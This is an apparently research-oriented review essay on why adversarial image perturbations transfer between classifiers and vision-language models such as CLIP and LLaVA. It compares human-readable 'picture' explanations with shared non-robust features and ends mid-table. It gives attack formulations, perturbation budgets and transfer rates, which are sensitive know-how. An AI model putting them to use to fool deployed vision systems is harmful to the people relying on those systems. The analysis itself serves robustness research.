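A simple approximation shows why a negative might appear. For a small perturbation δ, the classifier's score for the correct class changes by about w · δ, where w is the gradient of that score. Within a pixel budget ε, the most damaging choice is:

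δ = −ε · sign(w), which lowers the score by ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|

If the gradient looks like the object, the perturbation will look like its negative. But the sum runs over every pixel value, so patterns that mean nothing to people count towards it just as a visible outline does. We can see a shark in the perturbation without knowing how much it contributes to the sum.

In one example, DenseNet-121 correctly labels a photograph of a tree frog with 87.5% confidence. After the researchers subtract the averaged frog-shaped features, it labels the photograph an African chameleon with 81.0% confidence. Masking could explain why the classifier became less sure of the frog label, but not so easily why it became confident in the chameleon label, because a frog with slightly less contrast still looks much more like a frog than a chameleon.

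Menn and colleagues compared their perturbations only with random noise. A useful control would have been to subtract a faint copy of the photograph from itself, within the same perturbation budget. If that had fooled the classifiers about as often, loss of contrast would have been enough to explain the effect. They also did not test untrained networks, whose gradients might follow the edges in a photograph even though the networks have learned nothing about the object.

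Masking did appear across very different attacks. The Square attack and the One-pixel attack use trial and error instead of gradients, yet their averaged perturbations also showed the source object. These runs were small because they needed so much computing. The Square attack was run on 40 images and the One-pixel attack on ten, at around 80 hours per image. The three gradient-based attacks also produced similar perturbations after averaging. Within the object's outline, the cosine similarity between different attacks was 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 for single-model perturbations.

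The picture explanation depends on the generation effect, the addition of features from another class, but Menn and colleagues offer much less evidence for it. Their two ImageNet examples of targeted attacks turn a Siamese cat into a tiger and a hen into a cock. The cat's fur becomes more orange and its stripes stronger, and the hen's crest grows larger and redder. For display, the researchers enlarged the perturbations until the biggest change was half the full range. They report no human test or transfer rate for targeted attacks.

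The pairs are also unusually favourable. A Siamese cat already has most of a tiger's shape, so the perturbation has to add little. Menn and colleagues chose similar classes because a car can be turned into a snake in many ways, and perturbations from different networks tend to cancel when averaged. They link this variety to the difficulty of transferring targeted attacks.

However, this account doesn't fit the picture explanation very well. If one network's perturbation contains a snake across the bonnet and another's contains one along the door, averaging them may produce a blur, but other models should still be able to recognise the snake in each perturbation alone. Single-model targeted attacks transfer poorly, which suggests that any drawings in their perturbations are too noisy or incomplete to work by themselves.

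M-Attack avoids the cancellation because it uses all its encoders to optimize one perturbation toward the same target image. Liu and colleagues also optimized a shared perturbation, but with larger ensembles, and they altered various photographs to target cats, cars, ships, deer and birds. At a budget of 64, four times the usual maximum, the altered images show antlers, tyres and feathers. Liu and colleagues describe the attack at that budget as turning into image generation, so we can't judge from these images how much a perturbation draws at a budget of 8 or 16.

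### The outline and the background

To test whether the recognisable features cause the errors, Menn and colleagues used hand-labelled outlines to split each averaged perturbation into the part covering the object and the part covering the background. They then applied each part alone at the same strength.

Perturbing only the object cut the test models' accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background cut it to between 61% and 69%, even though the background covered slightly more of the image. A stronger background perturbation had little more effect. In the version without added noise, a perturbation five times as strong as the original, at 10% of the range, cut accuracy to as low as 11.3% when applied to the object, but never below 61.4% when applied only to the background.

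This shows convincingly that the pixels on the object matter most, but not that the readable pattern on them is responsible, because the outline also encloses every other pattern there. A classifier that relied on some invisible texture in a frog's skin would also be most vulnerable to changes in the frog's pixels. Menn and colleagues acknowledge that recognisable features are hard to define and that they settled for an inclusive definition. A better test would keep the perturbation on the object but scramble it so that people could no longer recognise anything in it.

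Menn and colleagues tried something closer to this in the 2022 paper. They set the weaker values in averaged perturbations to zero, which removed much of the background noise, and showed that what remained could still make ResNet-50 label a wallet as a mailbag. They concluded that recognisable information was the key cause of the errors. But this method keeps all strong values, whether or not people can recognise anything in them, and they supported their conclusion with examples instead of a success rate. In the 2023 version, they claim only that recognisable features play an important part.

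These results don't show that people can read the perturbations at their real strength. The 2022 paper shows a photograph of a cab that classifiers mistake for an ambulance, and notes that people may not readily notice the change. The 80.7% figure measures what people can recognize after a computer has removed the photograph, inverted what is left and magnified it. Testing whether a perturbation influences people while it is still part of the image requires a different kind of experiment.

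### Later evidence on readability and transfer

Later studies have found the same association with other methods, though those described here did not repeat the naming test. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist attacks by training it on perturbed images. Such classifiers are known for gradients that people can interpret, so their perturbations should be more readable without averaging.

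Awad and colleagues compared untargeted attacks from four small architectures, each with and without adversarial training, at a budget of 16. Switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained victims from 48.1% to 13.2%, but lowered that of ordinary victims only from 32.9% to 26.6%.

They attribute the improvement to features that correspond to whole objects. Their evidence is maps of which pixels most affect a classifier's output. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. These maps show which features the surrogates used, but do not establish that those features made the perturbations transfer. The small gain against ordinary classifiers also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the surrogate and victim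 being trained in the same way.

The clearest challenge to a causal reading comes from *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), which computed universal perturbations using pools of up to 64 CLIP encoders and a budget of 12. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern added to every image, so it cannot be a negative of whatever each photograph shows. Across eight classification datasets, untargeted perturbations computed on one encoder removed 48% of the accuracy of unseen encoders. This rose to 69% with a pool of 16 and 76% with a pool of 64.

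As the pool grew, transfer improved and the patterns also became clearer to people. Many resembled buildings mixed with scraps of nonsense text, but CLIP encoders matched them to unrelated concepts, including some related to cheese.

That result is limited because the researchers judged the patterns themselves, and because an untargeted attack has no particular object to depict, so there is no right answer for people and encoders to agree on. Huang and colleagues note that in targeted attacks, what people see generally matches the model's output. But their results with buildings show that a perturbation can become both more recognisable and more transferable without the model responding to what people recognise.

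## Training classifiers on perturbations alone

The strongest evidence for the shared-weakness explanation comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed photographs towards a wrong class, labelled each one as that class, and trained a new classifier on the result. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance, so the perturbations must have carried information about their target classes. That information might consist of patterns people can't see or a very faint picture.

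### Useful features that a small change can reverse

A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change an attacker may make. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for the simplest kind of feature, a weighted sum of the pixel values:

robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε ‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖_Σ

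The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. In the second term, a is the list of weights, ε is the budget, ‖a‖∗ measures how far each unit of budget can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ measures how much the sum varies between ordinary images. If the result is negative, the feature is non-robust. The blueness of the top half of a picture, for example, varies a lot between photographs, so a small change hardly affects what it indicates. A faint, fine-grained pattern may vary so little that the same change reverses what the pattern indicates.

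Goh also showed that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature covers more than hidden patterns. Combining a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition, even though all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature, which may be plainly visible.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. For each training image x, they chose a target class t and searched for a nearby image that the classifier would assign to t:

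x_adv = arg min L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the classifier's loss, which is low when the classifier confidently assigns x′ to t. The limit ε applied to the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), not to each pixel value. It was 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If the changes are spread evenly over the image, each value can change by about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, much less than the 16 commonly allowed in attacks on vision-language models.

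They then gave x_adv the label t, trained a classifier from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. They chose the target classes in two ways. In the random scheme, every class was equally likely, so the visible object was almost useless for predicting the label. In the fixed scheme, each class moved to the next one on the list, so every image of a dog, for example, was labeled "frog". The visible object then predicted the training label perfectly, but a classifier that learned from it would mislabel unaltered photographs of dogs as frogs.

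| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups animal photographs into nine classes, but 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on are dogs. If the test set keeps those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time, which makes the Restricted ImageNet results harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 results.

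The fixed scheme gives the more striking result. Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2%. Each training image contained a full-contrast object, such as a dog, and a tiny perturbation, and the classifier relied more on the perturbation.

They also repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained classifier, which has learned to resist attacks of this size. New classifiers trained on these images scored 25.2% in the random scheme and 5.8% in the fixed scheme. The fixed-scheme classifier gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had mostly learned from the visible objects. Perturbations from adversarially trained classifiers tend to look more like their targets than ordinary ones do, so we would expect them to be the better drawings. At this small size, however, new classifiers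 learned much less from them.

To connect these results to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-scheme images that they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The same was true of targeted attacks. Five architectures is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show whether the perturbations were faint pictures of the target, because a classifier that could learn from such pictures would presumably also be easier to fool with them.

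### How much robust signal the perturbations carried

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raised the objection closest to the picture explanation, which is that the perturbations may have contained weak traces of ordinary robust features and the new classifiers may have learned from those.

Goh tested this with an adversarially trained linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of pixels for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Because these sums are linear, one can prove that they resist perturbations up to a given size. Goh then trained another linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only the ten sums from each image. It scored 23.5% on unaltered photographs in the random scheme and 6.8% in the fixed scheme.

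The first figure is well above chance. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that number matches the result for Restricted ImageNet, not CIFAR-10. If the total is instead the 63.3% for CIFAR-10, Goh's robust features account for about a quarter of the improvement over guessing. This is a lower bound, since more complex robust features might have captured more. But in the fixed scheme, the robust features did worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy there.

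An example in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, helps explain the difference. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1 towards the new label. Write y = 1 for the label "cat" and y = −1 for "dog". With random labels, half the images keep their original label, which gives y · f = 1.1, and half get the wrong one, which gives y · f = −0.9. The average is:

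(1.1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.1

The perturbation creates a small positive correlation that a classifier could learn. In the fixed scheme, every image gets the wrong label, so the average is −0.9, and a classifier that used the feature would learn it backwards.

The same reasoning applies to a faint picture. If a perturbation only adds a cat at a few percent of normal contrast to a full-contrast dog, a classifier that uses cat and dog shapes will learn to label dogs as cats. It should then fail on real photographs, but the fixed-scheme classifier often succeeded. Engstrom and colleagues also use this argument against Goh's mixed features, because an attack would flip only the useless part of such a feature and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label.

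This is the best argument against a pure picture explanation, but it rules out less than it might seem. Goh's features are crude templates, and Goh proved their robustness only up to a perturbation size of 0.25, half of what the attack allowed. More importantly, a feature can be recognisable without being robust. People can recognise a cat's whiskers, but whiskers cover few pixels and have little contrast, so a small perturbation could add or remove them. The experiment shows that new classifiers learned from fragile patterns, but it doesn't show that people can't see those patterns.

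### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

Another objection is that the new classifier may have copied the old one. The old classifier assigned each perturbed image to its new label, so the training set consists of examples of its predictions. Eric Wallace made this argument in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), with experiments on other kinds of mislabelled images.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that the new classifier copies features from the old one, which they say is their own hypothesis. Copying the features would not help if they weren't useful on real images. They suggest that a classifier in one of Wallace's experiments might label a horse "frog" because it stands on a green background, and that a new classifier could then learn that green suggests a frog. People can see green, so a label that looks absurd to a person can still be connected to something visible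 in the image.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made a similar point about perturbations. Planes usually appear against blue skies, so pushing a picture of a dog towards "plane" may make it bluer. Nakkiran tried to remove anything of this kind by looking for perturbations that would fool one classifier f but not an ensemble of ten others, f₁ to f₁₀:

minimise over x′: L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

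The first term pushes f towards predicting the target class t, and the second keeps the other classifiers predicting the true class y. All the classifiers were small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on new classifiers outside the ensemble.

| | Fools f | Transfers to a new classifier | Accuracy after training on the perturbed images |
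|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, pixel budget 8 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, pixel budget 8 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary attack, overall size 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, overall size 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The last column repeats the fixed relabelling scheme. Training on Nakkiran's perturbations failed because the new classifiers learned from the visible objects. They scored 70.8% and 75.9% against the shifted labels. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this result also weakens Wallace's objection. These images represent the old classifier's decisions just as well as the ordinary ones do, but the new classifiers learned nothing useful from them.

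Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are bugs, meaning quirks of one classifier that reflect nothing in the data. In another demonstration, each image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task while resisting very large perturbations. A ResNet was trained on it until it had memorised the wrong labels. Perturbing the test images by about half a percent of the distance from black to white then changed its answer on almost all of them. The images contain no subtle pattern worth learning, so the weakness came from overfitting.

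Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They took Nakkiran's result as support, since classifiers failed to learn from the perturbations that didn't transfer. The result also closely fit the trend line from their five architectures.

Both are right, but Nakkiran's result doesn't favour either explanation of transfer. The second term in the objective penalises anything that would affect the ensemble, whether it is a hidden pattern shared by all the classifiers or a recognisable drawing of a plane. The method therefore removes both and leaves only what is specific to f.

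Nakkiran's results from an ordinary attack with a pixel budget of 8 also complicate the claim that classifiers rely more on the perturbation than on the visible object. A new classifier trained on the attacked images scored 23.7% on the true labels but 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it relied more on the object. Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite with a smaller perturbation and more optimisation steps. The result evidently depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation.

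### Fragile parts of visible objects

The whiskers example comes from Springer and colleagues, who asked whether fragile features belong to visible objects. They trained classifiers on perturbations, then tested them on images in which only robust features were informative.

Ilyas and colleagues had devised a way to make such images. To make a "cat", they started with an unrelated picture and altered it until an adversarially trained classifier represented it internally in the same way as a real photograph of a cat. The result should contain only the information about cats that this classifier uses. To check the method, they trained an ordinary classifier on such images. Under attack with an overall size of 0.25, it was 48.2% accurate, compared with 4.5% for an ordinary classifier trained on the original photographs.

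Springer and colleagues used the method to build a test set instead. A classifier trained in the fixed scheme has learned the correct labels for fragile patterns but the wrong labels for visible objects. If it can still correctly identify images built to contain only robust features, some of the fragile patterns it learned must accompany those features.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on the robustness of the model used to make the test images. This was a small effect, since chance is 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet with reduced images, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, where chance is 11.1%. The gap over chance was larger, but dogs dominate this dataset, so a classifier could beat 11.1% by often answering "dog" unless the test set was balanced.

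Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher in the random scheme, at 21.4% to 23.4%, but leaked robust features could explain part of that. The results suggest that some fragile patterns belong to visible objects, though they don't show that most do.

The study also examined how widely classifiers share features. An ordinary classifier recognised 58.3% of test images made in this way with another ordinary classifier, 79.9% of those made with a slightly robust one, and 56.3% of those made with the most robust one. Slightly robust classifiers therefore seem to use features that other classifiers also use, while many features of ordinary classifiers are less widely shared. This fits poorly with the simplest shared-weakness explanation, in which any two classifiers trained on similar data learn much the same fragile features.

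### Adversarially trained surrogates

There is a mathematical reason to expect adversarially trained surrogates to draw more recognisable perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes of images whose averages are μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how images vary within a class. The best ordinary classifier has a gradient in the direction

Σ⁻¹ μ

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ strengthens patterns that vary little between images, even if they are faint. Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as though Σ were closer to the identity matrix, for which the gradient is μ. Moving an image in that direction adds the difference between the two class averages, which is a blurred picture of what distinguishes the classes. Real networks are far more complicated, but their gradients also become easier to interpret after adversarial training, which is consistent with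 this analysis.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, measured what this does to targeted transfer. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and assigned each a random target class. They computed perturbations with a pixel budget of 16 on versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. The column headings below give the overall size of the perturbations used in that training:

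| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Size 0.1 | Size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A perturbation of size 0.1, spread over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on the scale of 0 to 255. Training against perturbations this small still roughly doubled success on VGG-16 and raised it from almost zero to 11% on CLIP, which was trained on captions instead of ImageNet labels. More adversarial training reduced success on the convolutional networks (the first three victims) but not on the two transformers.

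Springer and colleagues suggest that a highly robust surrogate ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary victims use, so its perturbations leave those features alone. A simplified linear model shows how this could produce a peak. Suppose the surrogate's gradient consists of three unrelated parts:

- a robust part that the victim shares, with squared length R
- a fragile part that the victim shares, with squared length C
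- a fragile part peculiar to the surrogate, with squared length U

Suppose also that adversarial training multiplies both fragile parts by a factor s, from 1 for an ordinary surrogate down to 0 for one with no fragile features. For a perturbation of overall size ε along the surrogate's gradient, the change in the victim's score is:

ε (R + sC) / √(R + s²(C + U)), which is largest at s = C / (C + U)

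The most robust surrogate would always be best if the victim shared none of the surrogate's fragile features (C = 0), and an ordinary surrogate would be best if it shared all of them (U = 0). A peak between these extremes implies that the victim shares some but not all. The model also fits the later peak for transformers, which would share fewer fragile features with a convolutional ResNet. It leaves out a great deal, including how repeated steps change the gradient. R also measures robust features whether or not people can recognise them.

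Awad and colleagues published a larger study in December 2025. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, chose the four small surrogates and eight larger victims from these, and used 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The effect at first seems weaker in this study, because adversarially trained surrogates reduced the accuracy of ordinary victims by only about six points more than ordinary surrogates did.

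The strength of the training may help explain this. Awad and colleagues trained against changes of up to 2 per pixel value, or an overall size of about 3. This is thirty times the level that Springer and colleagues found worked best on convolutional networks, so the surrogates were probably trained well past the most effective strength. The attacks Awad and colleagues tested were also untargeted, so ordinary surrogates were already fairly effective.

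The advantage was much larger when the victims were adversarially trained too. Among convolutional networks, attacks from one adversarially trained model on another reduced the other's accuracy to 9.0%. Awad and colleagues also found that ordinary surrogates sometimes worked well, such as DenseNet-121 against DenseNet-201 or a small vision transformer against a larger one. Closely related networks seem to share far more fragile features than unrelated ones do.

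*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four architectures on 500 images that all the models classified correctly. A plain, untargeted gradient attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, with a pixel budget of 16, produced perturbations that fooled the other three ordinary classifiers in 6.2% of cases on average. The same attack on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of transformer, fooled the four ordinary classifiers in 78.5% of cases.

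This comparison changes the architecture as well as the training, so it overstates the effect of adversarial training alone. When the surrogate and victim were both based on ResNet-50 and the budget was smaller, at 4, perturbations from the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one in only 5.6% of cases, and perturbations from the ordinary model fooled the adversarially trained one in 0.4%.

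Wang and colleagues warn that an untargeted attack at a budget of 16 may succeed by damaging the image in general, without exploiting anything the models share. They therefore prefer a budget of 4, or targeted attacks. With the ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, the plain attack had a success rate of 2.8% at a budget of 4 and 0.0% when targeted.

They also mapped which pixel values each classifier was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common, while those of adversarially trained classifiers overlapped, mostly on the objects in the images. Ordinary classifiers still share some weaknesses, since a more elaborate attack on the same ordinary ResNet-50 reached 71.9% at a budget of 16. But the lack of overlap between their maps suggests that any shared patterns make up a small part of each classifier's gradient, which would explain why attackers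 need ensembles or random transformations to bring them out.

One part of the study is particularly relevant to vision-language models. Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, either its usual CLIP encoder or one of three adversarially trained encoders. They then ran untargeted attacks at two budgets:

| Surrogate encoder | Victim encoder | Budget 4 | Budget 16 |
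|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIP (white-box) | 35.0% | 39.6% |
| Adversarially trained | CLIP | 0.8–2.4% | 28.2–31.0% |
| CLIP | Adversarially trained | 0.0–0.6% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Adversarially trained | Another adversarially trained | 6.0–11.8% | 23.8–34.8% |

Attacks computed on CLIP itself were nearly as successful at a budget of 4 as at 16. Perturbations from the adversarially trained encoders hardly affected CLIP at 4, but at 16 they were about three-quarters as successful as those computed on CLIP. We would expect this if CLIP responds both to fragile patterns, which need little contrast, and to robust ones, which need more.

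General damage to the image probably can't explain the whole increase, because perturbations from CLIP at the same budget of 16 almost never fooled the adversarially trained encoders. However, the attacks were untargeted, so the results don't show whether the perturbations depicted anything. The encoders also shared a language model and basic architecture, which may have made transfer easier.

### Why these results favour a mixture

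Perturbations seem to transfer partly because they are faint pictures of the target and partly through hidden patterns that models share. If they were only faint pictures, training on them in the fixed scheme should have produced a classifier that got real photographs wrong. Shared patterns can't be the whole explanation either, because making the surrogate slightly robust removes some of them, yet it made targeted attacks much stronger, especially across different architectures. As surrogates became more robust still, the attacks weakened on convolutional victims, which suggests that fragile patterns had been contributing too.

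How much each explanation contributes probably depends on how closely the surrogate and victim are related. Between two similar networks, shared fragile patterns may account for most of the transfer. Between a convolutional classifier and CLIP, attacks based on those patterns almost never succeeded, and most of the transfer came from features that survive adversarial training. Some of the fragile patterns may be small parts of visible objects, which would make the two explanations less distinct.

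The linear model also suggests how this might apply to M-Attack, which uses several ordinary CLIP encoders as surrogates. If M encoders have unrelated peculiarities, averaging their gradients reduces U to about U/M but leaves both R and C unchanged:

change in the victim's score = ε (R + C) / √(R + C + U/M)

Adding encoders to the ensemble increases the robust part and the shared fragile part of the perturbation by the same proportion. The shapes would therefore become clearer as transfer improved even if C were much larger than R, which supports the earlier caution about ensembles. Determining how much of the transfer the shapes cause would require measuring R and C separately for the encoders and victims used.

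## Whether the same perturbations sway people

A person can serve as one more victim, and one that an attacker cannot optimise against directly. If a perturbation transfers because it depicts its target, it should have some effect on people too. Several experiments have looked for such an effect, but they measure three different abilities:

- noticing that someone has altered the image
- naming the thing that the perturbation is meant to show
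- being nudged, which means choosing the target more often than before, perhaps without seeing anything odd

If the perturbation draws a picture of the target that any competent viewer could make out, people should be able to say what it shows, at least once its contrast is high enough for human eyes. Noticing that an image has been altered isn't evidence of this, because people also notice meaningless static. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to look for tampering, the participants flagged 42% of M-Attack-V2's images at a perturbation budget of 16, but this doesn't show whether they could see the target.

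A shift in people's choices towards the target shows that people and models share some features. That counts against the strictest shared-weakness explanation, in which the patterns don't affect people at all. But a feature can sway a choice without being a picture of the target. For example, a greenish tint might make someone more likely to guess "frog" than "cat" without looking like a frog.

### Brief exposures

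In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. Participants then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The exposures were kept short because people make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered photographs, so even a small influence can change the error rate.

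The researchers computed the perturbations on ten convolutional classifiers with a budget of 32, twice what M-Attack uses. They gave the classifiers an extra input layer that blurs the image more towards its edges, as the eye does, so the perturbations couldn't rely on detail that people can't resolve. They kept only the images that fooled all ten classifiers.

As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This preserves the perturbation's strength and texture, but its details no longer line up with the parts of the photograph they were computed for. On two classifiers outside the ensemble, the upright perturbations cut accuracy to between 6% and 17%, while the flipped ones left it between 85% and 95%.

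People were affected far less. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the average error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones (95% confidence interval).

A perturbation can cause extra errors without showing people anything of the target, by obscuring the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. In an untimed version of the experiment with cats and dogs, people still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that obscured details may explain some of the original effect.

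Elsayed and colleagues addressed this objection with a further condition. They showed photographs that belonged to neither class, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog", with a perturbation budget of 40, and participants still had to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. These photographs contained no cat or dog to obscure, so the perturbation must have added something that favoured the target. The bias was clear only when people answered quickly.

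This is good evidence that the perturbations nudge people's choices, but participants had only two labels to choose from, and people with unlimited time generally still identified the original object. The researchers had also tried to tailor the perturbations to human vision, so the result might not carry over to ordinary attacks. The blurring layer may not have mattered much, though, since Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable benefit from it in their later experiments.

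### Longer looks at smaller perturbations

Those later experiments had no time limit and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, which are typical of attacks on models. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" They could not answer by identifying the object, because it was the same in both copies. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment.

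Veerabadran and colleagues generated the perturbations using an ensemble of six classifiers. At each step of the optimisation, they randomly rotated, rescaled and shifted the image so that the result would work at different viewing angles and distances. M-Attack's random crops similarly favour patterns that survive changes of size and position.

In one experiment, the researchers perturbed one copy to look more like its true class and the other to look less like it. Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the copy that the classifiers favoured 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, one copy had a perturbation towards a new class and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. People chose the favoured copy 55% to 57% of the time, and did the same when the two copies had perturbations towards different classes, such as cat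 and truck.

The cat-and-truck design gives the most convincing evidence that the perturbations' effect on people is specific to the target. People saw the same pairs of images whether they were asked about cats or trucks, and their choices depended on the question. If they had been picking the more distorted copy, the question would have made no difference.

The bias grew with the budget, but people chose the predicted image significantly more often than chance even at a budget of 2. In the cat-and-truck design they did so on 52% of trials. A classifier outside the ensemble chose it on 85.3%. To compare such figures, suppose that a viewer either detects the target or guesses at random among k options. If the viewer gives the predicted answer on a share p of trials, the share on which the viewer detects the target is:

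r = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This gives 4% for people and 71% for the classifier. The assumption is crude, since the perturbation could have influenced every trial very weakly. Either way, it guided the classifier reliably but barely guided people.

The gap is a problem for the picture explanation, although it might partly reflect the limits of human eyesight. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argue that people may miss tiny perturbations because of poor acuity and contrast sensitivity, not because they recognise objects differently. A change of 2 levels out of 255 is very faint. But even when the perturbation could change pixels by up to 16 levels, people made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered images. The perturbation slightly influenced how people compared images, but it didn't make them mistake the altered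 image for the target.

The mirrored control suggests that much of the effect depends on how the perturbation lines up with the photograph. For example, the perturbation might strengthen an existing edge so that the edge looks more like an ear. A mirror image of a cat is still a cat, so if the perturbation had been a free-standing picture laid over the photograph, people should have found the mirrored version just as cat-like. They preferred the unmirrored version, by about as much as in the cat-and-truck design.

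The researchers found that distortion did not explain people's choices, even though the unmirrored perturbations looked more distorted. If alignment matters this much, the picture may be in the altered image as a whole and only partly in the perturbation. Asking people to name a perturbation on its own, as Menn and colleagues did with magnified averages, could then underestimate how much the altered image resembles its target.

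Veerabadran and colleagues also checked whether the images that swayed people most were the ones that most affected a classifier outside the ensemble, as the picture explanation predicts. The two effects were correlated, but only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Random variation in people's answers would have weakened the correlations, but the images seem to have been pooled across all four budgets, which would have strengthened them because a larger budget has more effect on both people and classifiers.

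A final experiment compared two kinds of surrogate at a budget of 16. Each photograph had two copies perturbed toward the same target, one using convolutional networks and the other using vision transformers, the type of network that M-Attack uses. People judged the transformer version more target-like on roughly 60% of trials. The transformer perturbations had more visible structure, much of it along edges in the photograph, and people's preference was slightly stronger when the difference in edges was larger.

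This could help explain why M-Attack's perturbations contain visible shapes. But the experiment did not vary the question, so people may have favoured the copy with stronger edges whatever the target was. When the researchers used the cat-and-truck design to test perturbations from convolutional networks and transformers separately, people chose the predicted image 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for transformers, a difference that could easily be chance.

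### Guessing how a machine labelled an image

In eight experiments with about 1,800 participants, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an image. Five of the experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that other researchers had generated to make a classifier confidently label them as objects. For example, the classifier might label a pattern of red stitches as a baseball. The patterns have full contrast and no photograph underneath, so faintness can't explain a failure to see the object in them.

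People chose the machine's label over one random alternative 74% of the time. When there were 48 labels to choose from, about 90% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can decipher adversarial images. They suggested that this might help explain transfer, because the images may share real visual features with the objects that models mistake them for.

Zhou and Firestone went further with their "knowable noise" conjecture. They propose that attacks will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target if the attacks are visible, robust and transferable, and work on systems as accurate as people. The conjecture is close to the picture explanation but requires only resemblance. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily identify the targets without some idea of the possible labels.

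Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was much weaker than it sounded. In the test with 48 labels and 48 images, Zhou and Firestone counted participants as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on two or more images, along with half of those who matched it on exactly one. By that standard, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would agree with the machine. None of the 335 participants matched it on as many as half the images.

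Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of images on which people chose the machine's label. They also ran a new test with ten of the patterns, offering four labels for each. In one version the three alternatives to the machine's label were random, and in the other the researchers picked alternatives that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, an orange curve that the machine had labelled "volcano" came with "missile", "lighter" and "table lamp". The last column below shows r, calculated from their averages.

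| Images | Labels offered | Average agreement | Chance | Detected, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | 2 | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
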